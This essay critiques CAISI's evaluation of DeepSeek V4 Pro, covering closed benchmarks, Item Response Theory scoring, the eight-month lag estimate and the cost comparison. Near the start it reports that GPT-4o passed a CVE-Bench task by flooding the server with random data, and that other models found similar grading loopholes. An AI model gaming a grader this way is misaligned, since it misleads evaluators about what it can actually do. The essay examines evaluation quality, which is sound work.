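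CVE-Bench is an even better example, because CAISI's version was only partly closed. A model is supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server and prove it, for example by making the server stop responding. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead flooded the server with random data until it went down, and that the grading software counted this as a success. Several other models found similar loopholes. CVE-Bench's developers had also discovered such problems and released a corrected version, which CAISI planned to use. If CAISI had built the whole benchmark itself and kept it closed, CAISI would have had to find and fix every loophole alone.

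Secret test data also raises a separate problem of trust, though NIST has a long record of using it. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies submit software that NIST runs on photographs they have never seen. Truong and colleagues regard this as the gold standard for testing face recognition, and they attribute its credibility to published procedures, detailed error analysis and NIST's lack of a commercial stake in the result. In August 2026, NIST also began a programme that tests AI models for image analysis on data kept from their developers (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

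CAISI has no commercial stake in the result either. But its job includes assessing the AI of US adversaries, and no one expects a government to be as neutral about that as NIST can be between two makers of face-recognition software. CAISI therefore needs to publish at least as much about its methods as NIST did for face recognition, but for PortBench it has published less.

### Ways to disclose more without publishing the tasks

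Truong and colleagues' best proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private and its design public. The evaluator withholds the questions and answers but explains what the test is meant to measure, how it built the test and what evidence supports its interpretation of the scores. Truong and colleagues compare this to the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. To make PortBench's design public, CAISI would have to name the languages, explain how it chose the tools and wrote the test cases, and report how well a competent programmer does.

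An evaluator can also share data on a representative subset of tasks, as CAISI itself recommends, so that others can look for problems while the rest of the test stays hidden. Ten PortBench tasks with full transcripts would show outsiders what the models were asked to do, how the grading worked and where V4 Pro went wrong. CAISI would then have to retire those ten tasks. That is a real loss from a set of at most 120 or so, but a modest one if CAISI can write new ones.

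Publishing results for each task would have even less of a downside. CAISI could number the tasks and publish every model's score on each one without revealing what the tasks are. Outsiders could then look for the pattern that revealed the bad MMLU questions. They couldn't say what was wrong with a suspicious task, but they could tell CAISI which ones to check. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* favours releasing the questions and the models' answers as well. It accepts that some benchmarks should keep material private, and suggests giving access to verified researchers or publishing everything after a fixed delay.

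Publishing the tasks after a delay would suit PortBench, since CAISI has little reason to keep them secret once it has replaced them. Until then, it could let an outside auditor, such as a university group or another government's AI institute, inspect the tasks and rerun V4 Pro under a confidentiality agreement. An audit would do more to answer the charge of political bias than any document from CAISI could, provided the auditor was free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

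Hacking challenges allow a compromise because the answer is a short string that is easy to replace. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public copy of a set of challenges from Google DeepMind, has placeholders where the answers would be, so that programs collecting text from GitHub don't pick them up. The real answers are inside separate software packages that run the test. A determined person could still extract them, and the method doesn't address walkthroughs that people write later, but it prevents accidental contamination and takes almost no effort.

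CTF-Archive-Diamond needs none of these measures. Its challenges are already public, so CAISI would lose very little by publishing the names of the 285 it selected. Developers can already train on the whole archive, though the list would let them focus on those challenges. It would also let anyone with enough computing power rerun the test where V4 Pro trailed by the most.

### How CAISI's disclosure compares with its own guidance

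In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says the guidance is meant to support validity, transparency and reproducibility. The comment period ended on 31 March, about a month before the V4 Pro evaluation came out.

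The guidance was therefore a draft at the time, and even the final version would not have bound CAISI. But others have started to rely on it. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network that publishes advice for independent evaluators, referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 for questions specific to AI agents, such as how to design the software around a model and how to isolate it during a test.

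CAISI did best on the part about running tests, since it disclosed its hardware, settings, agent software and token limits. In July, it added that output tokens count in full towards those limits, while unique input is weighted at 23% and total input at 2%. Someone with a similar set of tasks could copy most of this setup.

CAISI told readers much less about how it chose its benchmarks. It said it had committed to its selection beforehand, but did not explain why rewriting command-line tools is a good measure of software engineering, or why PortBench should count as much as SWE-Bench Verified in that domain. Even if PortBench was uncontaminated, it might not measure software engineering well.

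In May, CAISI gave a margin of error for the overall capability score but not for individual benchmarks. The July report supplies the missing margins, but the one for V4 Pro's score on SWE-Bench Verified is larger than expected. Its standard error is 2.8 points, whereas a run on all 489 tasks should give about 2.0. An error of 2.8 points would fit a run on roughly 250 tasks, about half the benchmark. CAISI may have tested V4 Pro on only part of SWE-Bench Verified, although it marks only the hacking score as coming from a subset, or it may have calculated this margin differently. A list of the tasks each model attempted would settle the question, and publishing one would reveal no private test material because SWE-Bench Verified is already public.

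In November 2025, CAISI wrote that evaluators who can't share transcripts, for example because a benchmark is non-public, can still build confidence by describing how they configured the tests and how they checked the transcripts for cheating. In its May report on V4 Pro, CAISI described the configuration but not the checks. It did not say whether anyone reviewed the transcripts, whether the models had internet access, or what happened to a score if a model broke the rules. It could have answered all three questions in a paragraph without revealing any PortBench tasks.

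## How much of the eight-month gap depends on the choice of benchmarks?

Much of the gap depends on three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, V4 Pro does about as well as Opus 4.6, an American model less than three months older, and GPT-5.5 beats both by a few points. Keeping benchmarks non-public matters less than the critics supposed, because CTF-Archive-Diamond uses public challenges, and GPT-5.5 stays well ahead if we drop only the two non-public tests. The last step is the weakest, because CAISI converted V4 Pro's score into months by matching it with GPT-5, and GPT-5's published results don't obviously support that match.

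### How CAISI calculated the capability score

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. Item Response Theory (IRT) treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI used the simplest version, in which each task has one parameter, its difficulty:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Fitting the statistical model means finding the values of θ and δ that best match the record of which models solved which tasks.

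On CAISI's points scale, one unit of θ is worth about 174 points, and a lead of D points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by 10^(D/400). This formula gives the 14-fold difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points makes its odds about three times V4 Pro's. Combining the margins of error for each pair gives ranges of roughly 11 to 18 times for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 to 4 times for Opus 4.6. Chance variation is therefore a minor worry, but these margins don't measure how the scores would change with different benchmarks.

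The one-parameter formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, caution that this may not hold in complex tests. A more flexible formula counts some tasks more than others, so two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out. CAISI said it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Zhou and colleagues' results give some support for its predictive performance. When they tested 12 language models on 11 benchmarks, a neural-network version of the one-parameter method predicted 79.7% of the results correctly, against 80.0% for their own four-parameter method.

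The weights matter more. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. The results table has nine tests, and if only those are counted, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 get 20% each, because they are the only tests of cyber and abstract reasoning. PortBench, SWE-Bench Verified and the two science tests get 10% each, and the three mathematics tests just under 7% each. The three tests on which V4 Pro did badly therefore carry half the weight, though they make up a third of the tests.

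### Where the eight months come from

CAISI arrived at eight months in two ways. One was to match V4 Pro with GPT-5 and count the time between their release dates. *GPT-5*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model database, gives the model's release date as 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro's.

The other way was to measure the time between the trend lines for each country's frontier models. In July, CAISI defined a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. The gap between the lines depends on several generations of models, so a mistake about V4 Pro would shift the end of the Chinese line without invalidating the rest of it.

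The scores also give a rough conversion between points and months. If GPT-5 scored about 800, like V4 Pro, the American frontier rose about 460 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months, or a little over 50 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks, while changing the benchmarks can shift the estimated gap by months.

### Why the mathematics tests hardly count

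A test can only measure a difference in ability if its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the models taking it. In the one-parameter formula, a task gives p(1 − p) of information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It is 0.246 at 44%, V4 Pro's average on PortBench, but less than a sixth of that, 0.038, at 96%, V4 Pro's score on two of the mathematics sets.

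If a model gains 100 points of ability, its success rate on tasks it used to solve half the time rises to 64%. On tasks it used to solve 96% of the time, the rate rises to just under 98%. That is about one more correct answer on the 55 problems of PUMaC 2024, so one careless mistake could hide the whole improvement.

Combining these figures with CAISI's weights, and treating all the tasks in a benchmark as equally hard, gives a rough estimate of how much information each benchmark contributes to V4 Pro's score. CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 supply about two-thirds of it, and the three mathematics tests supply about 4%. Mathematics therefore hardly affects the score's precision, although it has a fifth of the nominal weight.

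Any sensible method would rely on the tests that still separate the models, so this isn't a bias against DeepSeek. Zhou and colleagues found that many popular benchmarks have become too easy to separate them. But mistakes in the three hard tests matter a lot, because there is little else to correct them.

### What happens without the disputed tests

Leaving out some tests and averaging the rest is a simple way to see how much the choice of tests matters. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is a plain average of the published scores. The figure in brackets weights each remaining domain equally, as CAISI did.

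| Tests counted | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 72.1% (63.1%) | 76.9% (70.7%) | 86.6% (83.1%) |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 79.9% (71.1%) | 81.3% (75.0%) | 88.9% (84.5%) |
| Also without CTF-Archive-Diamond | 87.8% (84.1%) | 87.2% (84.7%) | 91.8% (88.9%) |
| Only those three tests | 40.7% (40.7%) | 56.3% (56.3%) | 76.0% (76.0%) |

CAISI does not use these averages, but the weighted ones are closer to its method than they look. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that, under the one-parameter formula, a test-taker's total score contains all the information in the data about their ability. If every model takes the same tasks, ranking them by weighted average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by θ.

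Leaving out the two non-public tests reduces Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro from 4.8 points to 1.4 on the plain average, and GPT-5.5's lead from 14.4 to 9.0. GPT-5.5 is therefore still clearly ahead on the tests that outsiders can inspect. Removing CTF-Archive-Diamond as well makes V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 almost level, with V4 Pro slightly ahead on the plain average and slightly behind on the weighted one. GPT-5.5 still leads by four or five points on both averages.

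Brand and Lambert were therefore right to trace the large difference in scores to these three tests. If V4 Pro were level with Opus 4.6, it would lag by the two to three months between their release dates. CAISI found a similar lag in DeepSeek's own data, which put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old.

But the two models nearly tie partly because the tests are easy. On the same six, GPT-5.4 mini averages 84.8%, only seven percentage points below GPT-5.5, although the two are 511 points apart in CAISI's scores. An average that barely separates a small, cheap model from the best one is a poor measure of the frontier. The most useful of the six are SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, where no model in the May table scored above 81%. V4 Pro averages 74% on those two, Opus 4.6 75.5% and GPT-5.5 80%. So V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 on some tests that are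 still hard, though two tests are limited evidence.

Percentage gaps also shrink near the top of the scale, so it helps to convert the weighted averages back into points. If every task within a benchmark were equally difficult, the one-parameter formula would put GPT-5.5 about 215 points ahead of V4 Pro across all nine tests. The lead would be about 165 points without the two non-public tests, and about 80 without any of the three hard tests. By this rough calculation, the non-public tests account for about a quarter of GPT-5.5's lead, and the three hard tests together for a little over 60%.

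### Why the table gives 215 points and CAISI got 460

The rough calculation finds less than half of the distance that CAISI reported. No single test with a finite odds ratio gets near 460 points either. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap is widest in percentage terms, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge are about five times V4 Pro's, not 14 times. (GPT-5.5's perfect score on OTIS-AIME-2025 makes its odds there infinite, which is no help.)

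This doesn't mean CAISI made a mistake. Tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty, and the ones that every model solves, or that none does, bring two models' overall scores closer together. If both models always solved 20 out of 100 hacking challenges and neither ever solved 15 others, V4 Pro's 32% would consist of those 20 plus 12 of the remaining 65, and GPT-5.5's 71% would consist of those 20 plus 51 of the remaining 65. GPT-5.5's odds of solving one of those 65 would then be 16 times V4 Pro's. CAISI fitted individual tasks, so it could take these differences in difficulty into account. The other models in its pool also affected its difficulty estimates.

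The example uses invented numbers because CAISI has not published V4 Pro's results task by task. Outsiders can use the table to check the direction of the gap but not its size. Task-level results would let them recompute the 460 points and see how the fitted score changes when they drop any benchmark, which averages cannot properly show.

They would also show whether one number is a fair summary. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that the standards for educational testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure before anyone interprets a single total. In the one-parameter model, a 199-point deficit means that V4 Pro's odds of success should be a third of Opus 4.6's on every task. On OTIS-AIME-2025, its odds are nearly three times higher than Opus 4.6's, since V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. That could be luck, since the test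 has only 30 problems, but V4 Pro also scored higher on the other two mathematics sets. It seems to be better than Opus 4.6 at competition mathematics and considerably worse at hacking and rewriting software, which a single score of 800 doesn't show.

### The match with GPT-5

The eight-month gap depends on V4 Pro being about as capable as GPT-5, which is missing from the May table. CAISI published some of GPT-5's scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and V4 Pro outscored GPT-5 on all four tests that the December and May tables share. V4 Pro also did much better on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 scored 9.9% at its high reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*.

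| Benchmark | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0% | 73.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.9% | 90.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 95.7% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 9.9% (ARC Prize's scoring) | 46% (CAISI's scoring) |

CAISI may have changed its settings between December and April, and because no model appears in both tables, they don't show how much any change affected the scores. A more generous set-up might explain V4 Pro's ten-point lead on SWE-Bench Verified, but the scoring difference on ARC-AGI-2 could hardly explain a gap of 36 points.

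For the two models to be equal overall, GPT-5 must have outscored V4 Pro on other benchmarks, most likely those that test hacking. In December, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, and the next-best model in CAISI's table scored 49.5%. GPT-5 may also have beaten V4 Pro on PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, but CAISI hasn't published GPT-5's score on either.

ARC-AGI-2, one of the two closed tests that critics complained about, adds a lot to the gap in points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. But American models had only recently become good at it. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best verified commercial model in December 2025, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. V4 Pro, released less than five months later, scored 46%. Judged on this test alone, V4 Pro's lag is probably shorter than eight months. Dropping the test would therefore bring V4 Pro closer to today's best model in points but might well increase its estimated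 lag in months.

The comparison may also be indirect. At least seven of the 16 benchmarks behind CAISI's chart are missing from the May table. The July report names six older ones that remained in its pool: Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking, Breakpoint for software, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU for science and general knowledge. If GPT-5 was tested on the old hacking benchmarks and V4 Pro only on the new one, the two can be placed on the same scale only through other models tested on both, whose results show how hard the new benchmark is compared with the old ones.

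Linking scores from different tests requires many models that have taken both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites CAISI's evaluation as a good example of reporting capability and cost together under fixed conditions, but also shows how uncertain the links between tests can be. Seven AI systems had taken both versions of METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task AI can complete. With so few systems, an analyst could reliably detect a distortion of the scale only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. CAISI had 35 models in all and did not say how many took both the old and the new tests.

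The size of the pool can also affect the rankings. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmarks, models and fitting methods. They found that the methods that scale to large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI hasn't said which fitting method it used. Such an error is unlikely to reverse a 460-point gap, but it could easily move V4 Pro past one or two older American models, and each move would change the lag by months.

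CAISI also left unclear how it weights the benchmarks when a model has not taken all of them. If it fixed the weights across all 16, CTF-Archive-Diamond would share the cyber domain's weight with tests that V4 Pro apparently never took, while ARC-AGI-2 would keep all of its domain's weight. By the same rough calculation, ARC-AGI-2 would then supply about 45% of the information about V4 Pro instead of just under 30%, but the three hard tests together would still supply about 70%.

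### The estimated hacking score

CAISI used IRT to estimate V4 Pro's score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the challenges. This method estimates the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, uses the IRT formula to calculate its chance of solving each of the others, and averages the results. CAISI did not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted, how it selected them or why it didn't run the rest. The score was still an estimate in the July report.

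Filling the gaps could be circular if CAISI used V4 Pro's overall ability to do it, because the model's poor results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 would then have lowered its hacking score too. Using an ability estimated only from hacking tasks would avoid this. Either way, the capability score need not depend on the filled-in answers, because IRT can be fitted to only the tasks a model attempted. Missing tasks would then make the score less certain without lowering it.

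CAISI's margins of error suggest the subset was reasonably large. V4 Pro's margin is 28 points, the same as GPT-5.5's, while GPT-5.4 mini, which has no ARC-AGI-2 score, has a margin of 46. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that CAISI's method also produced a wider margin for Kimi K3, a later Chinese model whose hacking ability CAISI estimated from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

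Testing V4 Pro on only a small subset of the challenges could not explain its gap with GPT-5.5. If it had attempted only 50 challenges, chosen at random, the standard error on its score would be about 6.6 points, and GPT-5.5 is 39 points ahead. The 14-point gap with Opus 4.6 is less secure, since it would be only about two standard errors. But even if V4 Pro's true score were 46%, the same as Opus 4.6's, its plain average over all nine tests would rise only from 72.1% to 73.7%, still three points below Opus 4.6 and 13 below GPT-5.5.

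The selection of the subset is a bigger concern than its size. IRT would correct for V4 Pro attempting harder challenges if the difficulty estimates were good, but not for a fault in the set-up that made the model fail tasks it could have solved.

### What choosing the tests in advance rules out

V4 Pro's scores were so uneven that an evaluator who picked the tests after seeing the results could have produced almost any lag from two months upwards. CAISI said it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. If it did, it could not have run V4 Pro on more tests and kept only the nine that made the model look worst.

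CAISI did not publish the list before the tests or say when it settled on it, so readers have to take its word for the commitment. An evaluator can also have a good idea of the outcome before seeing any results for the model. By December 2025, CAISI knew that Chinese models did worst at hacking. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 33 points on Cybench and 15 on CVE-Bench, but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro, and it was slightly ahead on SMT 2025. Giving hacking a fifth of the weight was therefore likely to widen the gap.

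The December results also help CAISI, though, because they show that the new tests did not create the pattern of a small gap on exam-style questions and a large one on tasks that take many steps. The December suite did not include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the pattern was much the same.

CAISI was less careful when it presented the results. One figure compares two groups of benchmarks. The first contains tests that DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 Pro looks about level with American models. The second, according to the caption, contains tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. CAISI therefore picked the second group by its results, even if it hadn't picked the suite that way. The caption's description excludes the four tests in the suite on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. The same caption includes the statement about committing in advance, which a reader could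 easily think applies to the tests shown. The full results table is on the same page, and the selection affects the impression the figure gives but not the eight-month estimate, because the capability score uses all nine tests.

### What changed with GLM-5.2

CAISI's next full assessment of a Chinese model provides a partial check. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. V4 Pro came out less than two months before GLM-5.2, but the American model CAISI matched it with was four months older than GPT-5.2.

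GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored closer together than a four-month gap would suggest. GLM-5.2 led on six of the eight tests given to both models, but by about two points or less on all except CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 39.3% against V4 Pro's estimated 32%. It was two points behind on PortBench and one behind on PUMaC 2024. With the four domains weighted equally, GLM-5.2 averages 69.5%, V4 Pro 67.3% and GPT-5.5 83.9%. If the 16.6 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 correspond to about eight months, the 2.2 points between the two Chinese models correspond to about one.

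The rest probably came from something other than better scores on the shared tests. The evaluation no longer included ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, so each remaining domain presumably counted for more. CAISI had added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, but V4 Pro has no score. The pool of models had also changed, and refitting IRT with different models and tests can shift every score.

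CAISI also ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and said that scores were 5–10% lower without it. If that means percentage points, GLM-5.2's weighted average would be 1.3 to 2.5 points lower without the prompt, which would eliminate most or all of its lead over V4 Pro. V4 Pro's mathematics scores were the same as in May, so it was apparently tested without such a prompt in July.

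Because so much changed at once, the July report can't show the effect of dropping ARC-AGI-2 alone. The cleanest test would compare V4 Pro's capability score before and after the refit, but CAISI's July results table, unlike the one in May, omits capability scores. GPT-5.2 isn't in the table either, so the six-month match is as hard to check as the eight-month one. CAISI's separate hacking score put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, even though Opus 4.6 had scored about seven points higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond in May. "Similar" evidently covers a fairly wide range, and a two-month difference between lags is well within it.

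## How did the cost filter work, and what did it change?

Because of its cost filter, CAISI compared V4 Pro with a cheap American model, which made DeepSeek's price advantage look smaller than a comparison with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 would have. CAISI said only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, but this is doubtful, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost less and had mostly better public scores. The filter mattered less than the price CAISI used for V4 Pro. DeepSeek was already selling the model at a 75% discount when CAISI published its report, and at that price it would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

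### The rule and its gaps

To choose a model for the cost comparison, CAISI removed American models that "performed significantly worse on public benchmarks" than V4 Pro or that "cost significantly more per token". It reported that this left only GPT-5.4 mini.

CAISI did not say whether it started with all the American models on sale or just the ones it had tested. It also did not define "significantly". For test scores, the word may have its statistical meaning, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Prices have no margin of error, so for them it can only mean "by a large amount".

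The thresholds were fairly loose. GPT-5.4 mini passed despite scoring seven points below V4 Pro on OTIS-AIME-2025, a difference of about two problems out of 30. OpenAI also charged 29% more than DeepSeek for output and about five times as much for cached input, though 57% less for uncached input. Whether GPT-5.4 mini cost more "per token" depends on how CAISI combined the three prices, which it didn't explain.

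The filter also used public benchmarks, which would have let CAISI screen models it had not run itself by using published scores. But V4 Pro does better on public tests than in the overall capability score, so an American model with the same overall score could fail the filter.

GPT-5 is probably an example, since its SWE-Bench Verified score in CAISI's earlier tests was over ten points below V4 Pro's. CAISI thus matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 on capability and with GPT-5.4 mini on cost, and called both models similar to it.

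### Did any other American model qualify?

The table compares V4 Pro with some plausible candidates. Prices are in dollars per million tokens as of April 2026 and come mostly from Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a software developer's blog post from the day the model came out. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many subjects, which the models answered here without tools. Toolathlon tests long tasks that involve several pieces of software.

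| Model | Uncached input | Output | GPQA-Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | Toolathlon | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 | 90.1% | 37.7% | 51.8% | (reference) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | 88.0% | 28.2% | 42.9% | Yes, according to CAISI |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 90.4% | 33.7% | 49.4% | Apparently |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | 82.8% | 24.3% | 35.5% | Probably too weak |
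| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20 | $0.50 | 85.3% | 17.6% | no score | Probably too weak |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 94.3% | 44.4% | 48.8% | Too expensive |

The scores for V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*. Those for the two small OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*. Developers use different settings, so differences of a point or two mean little.

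Gemini 3 Flash is the most serious omission. Google offered a 90% discount on cached input above certain levels of repeated use (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*). With the discount, cached input costs $0.05, and all three of Google's prices are exactly two-thirds of OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 mini. If GPT-5.4 mini was cheap enough to pass the filter, Gemini 3 Flash must have been too, however CAISI combined the prices.

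Gemini 3 Flash also beat GPT-5.4 mini on all three tests in the table. On a fourth, MCP Atlas, which tests the use of external tools over many steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.4% (9to5Google, 2025), GPT-5.4 mini 57.7%, and V4 Pro 73.6%.

Google reported a score of 78% for Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-Bench Verified, and DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro was seven points lower than DeepSeek's. If Gemini 3 Flash had also dropped seven points under CAISI's settings, it would have scored about 71%, two points below GPT-5.4 mini. The Decoder's *Google makes Gemini 3 Flash the default for search* reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.2% on AIME 2025, the real math exam that OTIS-AIME-2025 imitates.

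CAISI may not have tested Gemini 3 Flash, since its results table has no Google models. Or it may have tested the model and got much lower scores than Google did. Google was still calling Gemini 3 Flash a preview, but DeepSeek was also calling V4 Pro a preview. If CAISI considered only models it had tested, it should have said that GPT-5.4 mini was the only one of those to qualify.

xAI had several cheap models. Its Grok 4.1 Fast easily passes on price, at the rates in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025). But LLMBase's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)*, which republishes scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts it 20 points below V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam.

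Grok 4.3 would have been a better match on price. xAI's *Grok 4.3* lists it at $1.25 for uncached input and $2.50 for output, both below V4 Pro's April list price, although Grok's cached input costs about 14 times as much as V4 Pro's. But it came too late. According to Codersera's developer guide *Grok 4.3* (2026), xAI opened general access on 30 April, a day before CAISI published.

The price of an earlier model, Grok 4.20, changed at some point. The price tracker *Public LLM API Prices* recorded $2 for input and $6 for output in March, while xAI's *Grok 4.20* later listed the same rates as for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.20 would have been cheap enough to pass the filter at the later price, but at the March price its output cost 72% more than V4 Pro's, a difference CAISI could reasonably have called significant.

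Anthropic's cheapest current model, Haiku 4.5, cost $1 for input and $5 for output. Its output price was only 11% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, so CAISI would have needed an oddly precise threshold to exclude it on price alone. CAISI probably left it out because it was too weak. On 30 coding tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a 13% pass rate for Haiku 4.5 and 67% for V4 Pro. DeepSeek chose those tasks and has not published them, so they couldn't count under CAISI's rule, but the gap is very large. Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 4.6 cost $15 for output, more than four times V4 Pro's price.

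American open-weight models are harder to fit into this method. CAISI's 2025 report included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for others to download. OpenAI doesn't sell access to it through its own service, so CAISI would have had to choose a hosting company's price to compare with DeepSeek's. Gpt-oss would probably have failed on performance anyway, because it was almost nine months old when V4 Pro came out.

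### What one task costs

CAISI compared the cost of running the two models on the tasks that both solved. The result depends on the types of tokens used as well as their number. An agent sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step, so most of its input is text the server has just processed, which costs much less than new input. A single exam question involves little input, and nearly all the cost comes from output.

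Take an agent that uses 500,000 tokens of cached input, 50,000 of uncached input and 20,000 of output to fix a bug. At the prices CAISI used, the two models cost almost the same:

| Tokens | V4 Pro: price per million | V4 Pro: cost | GPT-5.4 mini: price per million | GPT-5.4 mini: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 cached input | $0.0145 | $0.007 | $0.075 | $0.038 |
| 50,000 uncached input | $1.74 | $0.087 | $0.75 | $0.038 |
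| 20,000 output | $3.48 | $0.070 | $4.50 | $0.090 |
| Total | | $0.164 | | $0.165 |

V4 Pro saves $1.02 per million output tokens and about $0.06 per million cached ones, but costs an extra $0.99 per million uncached ones. If both models use the same number of tokens, one uncached input token therefore cancels the saving on about one output token, or on about 16 cached ones. Different kinds of work give quite different results:

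| Task | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 0 | 1,000 | 20,000 | $0.071 | $0.091 |
| Short summary of a long document | 0 | 100,000 | 2,000 | $0.181 | $0.084 |
| Long agent session | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | $0.238 | $0.330 |

V4 Pro is 21% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for the mathematics problem and 28% cheaper for the agent session, but more than twice as expensive for the summary. The summary requires the model to read a lot and write little, unlike any of CAISI's seven benchmarks. A company that mainly wanted to process new documents could therefore have found GPT-5.4 mini much cheaper, even though V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks.

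V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini use different numbers of tokens. On a benchmark of short questions, V4 Pro would be about 23% cheaper if both used the same number, because its output price is that much lower. To be 41% more expensive, it would have to write about 1.8 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini, and to be 53% cheaper, about 40% fewer. On the two benchmarks that use agents, caching could explain part of a large saving. But the width of CAISI's range suggests that the difference in token use mattered at least as much as the difference in price.

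### What the comparison leaves out

Leaving out the cost of failures matters little in mathematics. GPT-5.4 mini solved 90% of OTIS-AIME-2025 and V4 Pro 97%, so they must have solved at least 87% of the problems in common.

Each model solved only about 32% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, so the comparison left out at least two-thirds of them. It left out even more if the models solved different challenges. V4 Pro also attempted only some of the challenges.

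Failed attempts can be expensive, since a stuck agent may continue until it reaches its token limit. Suppose two models each solve 32 of 100 challenges at 16 cents apiece, but each failed attempt costs 20 cents for the first model and a dollar for the second. Including failures, the first model costs about 59 cents per solved challenge and the second about $2.28. CAISI's method would show a tie. CAISI has not published what either of the models it compared spent on failures, so readers can't tell which one benefited.

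Tasks that both models solved are also easier than average. If V4 Pro needs far more or far fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 mini as problems get harder, the comparison won't fully reflect that difference.

Excluding PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 made the mix of tests less varied. Of the seven that remained, five consist of questions the model answers in a single response, and three of them are mathematics contests. Only SWE-Bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond involve long sessions with tools. The "five out of seven" figure is therefore a weak guide for a customer who mainly uses agents.

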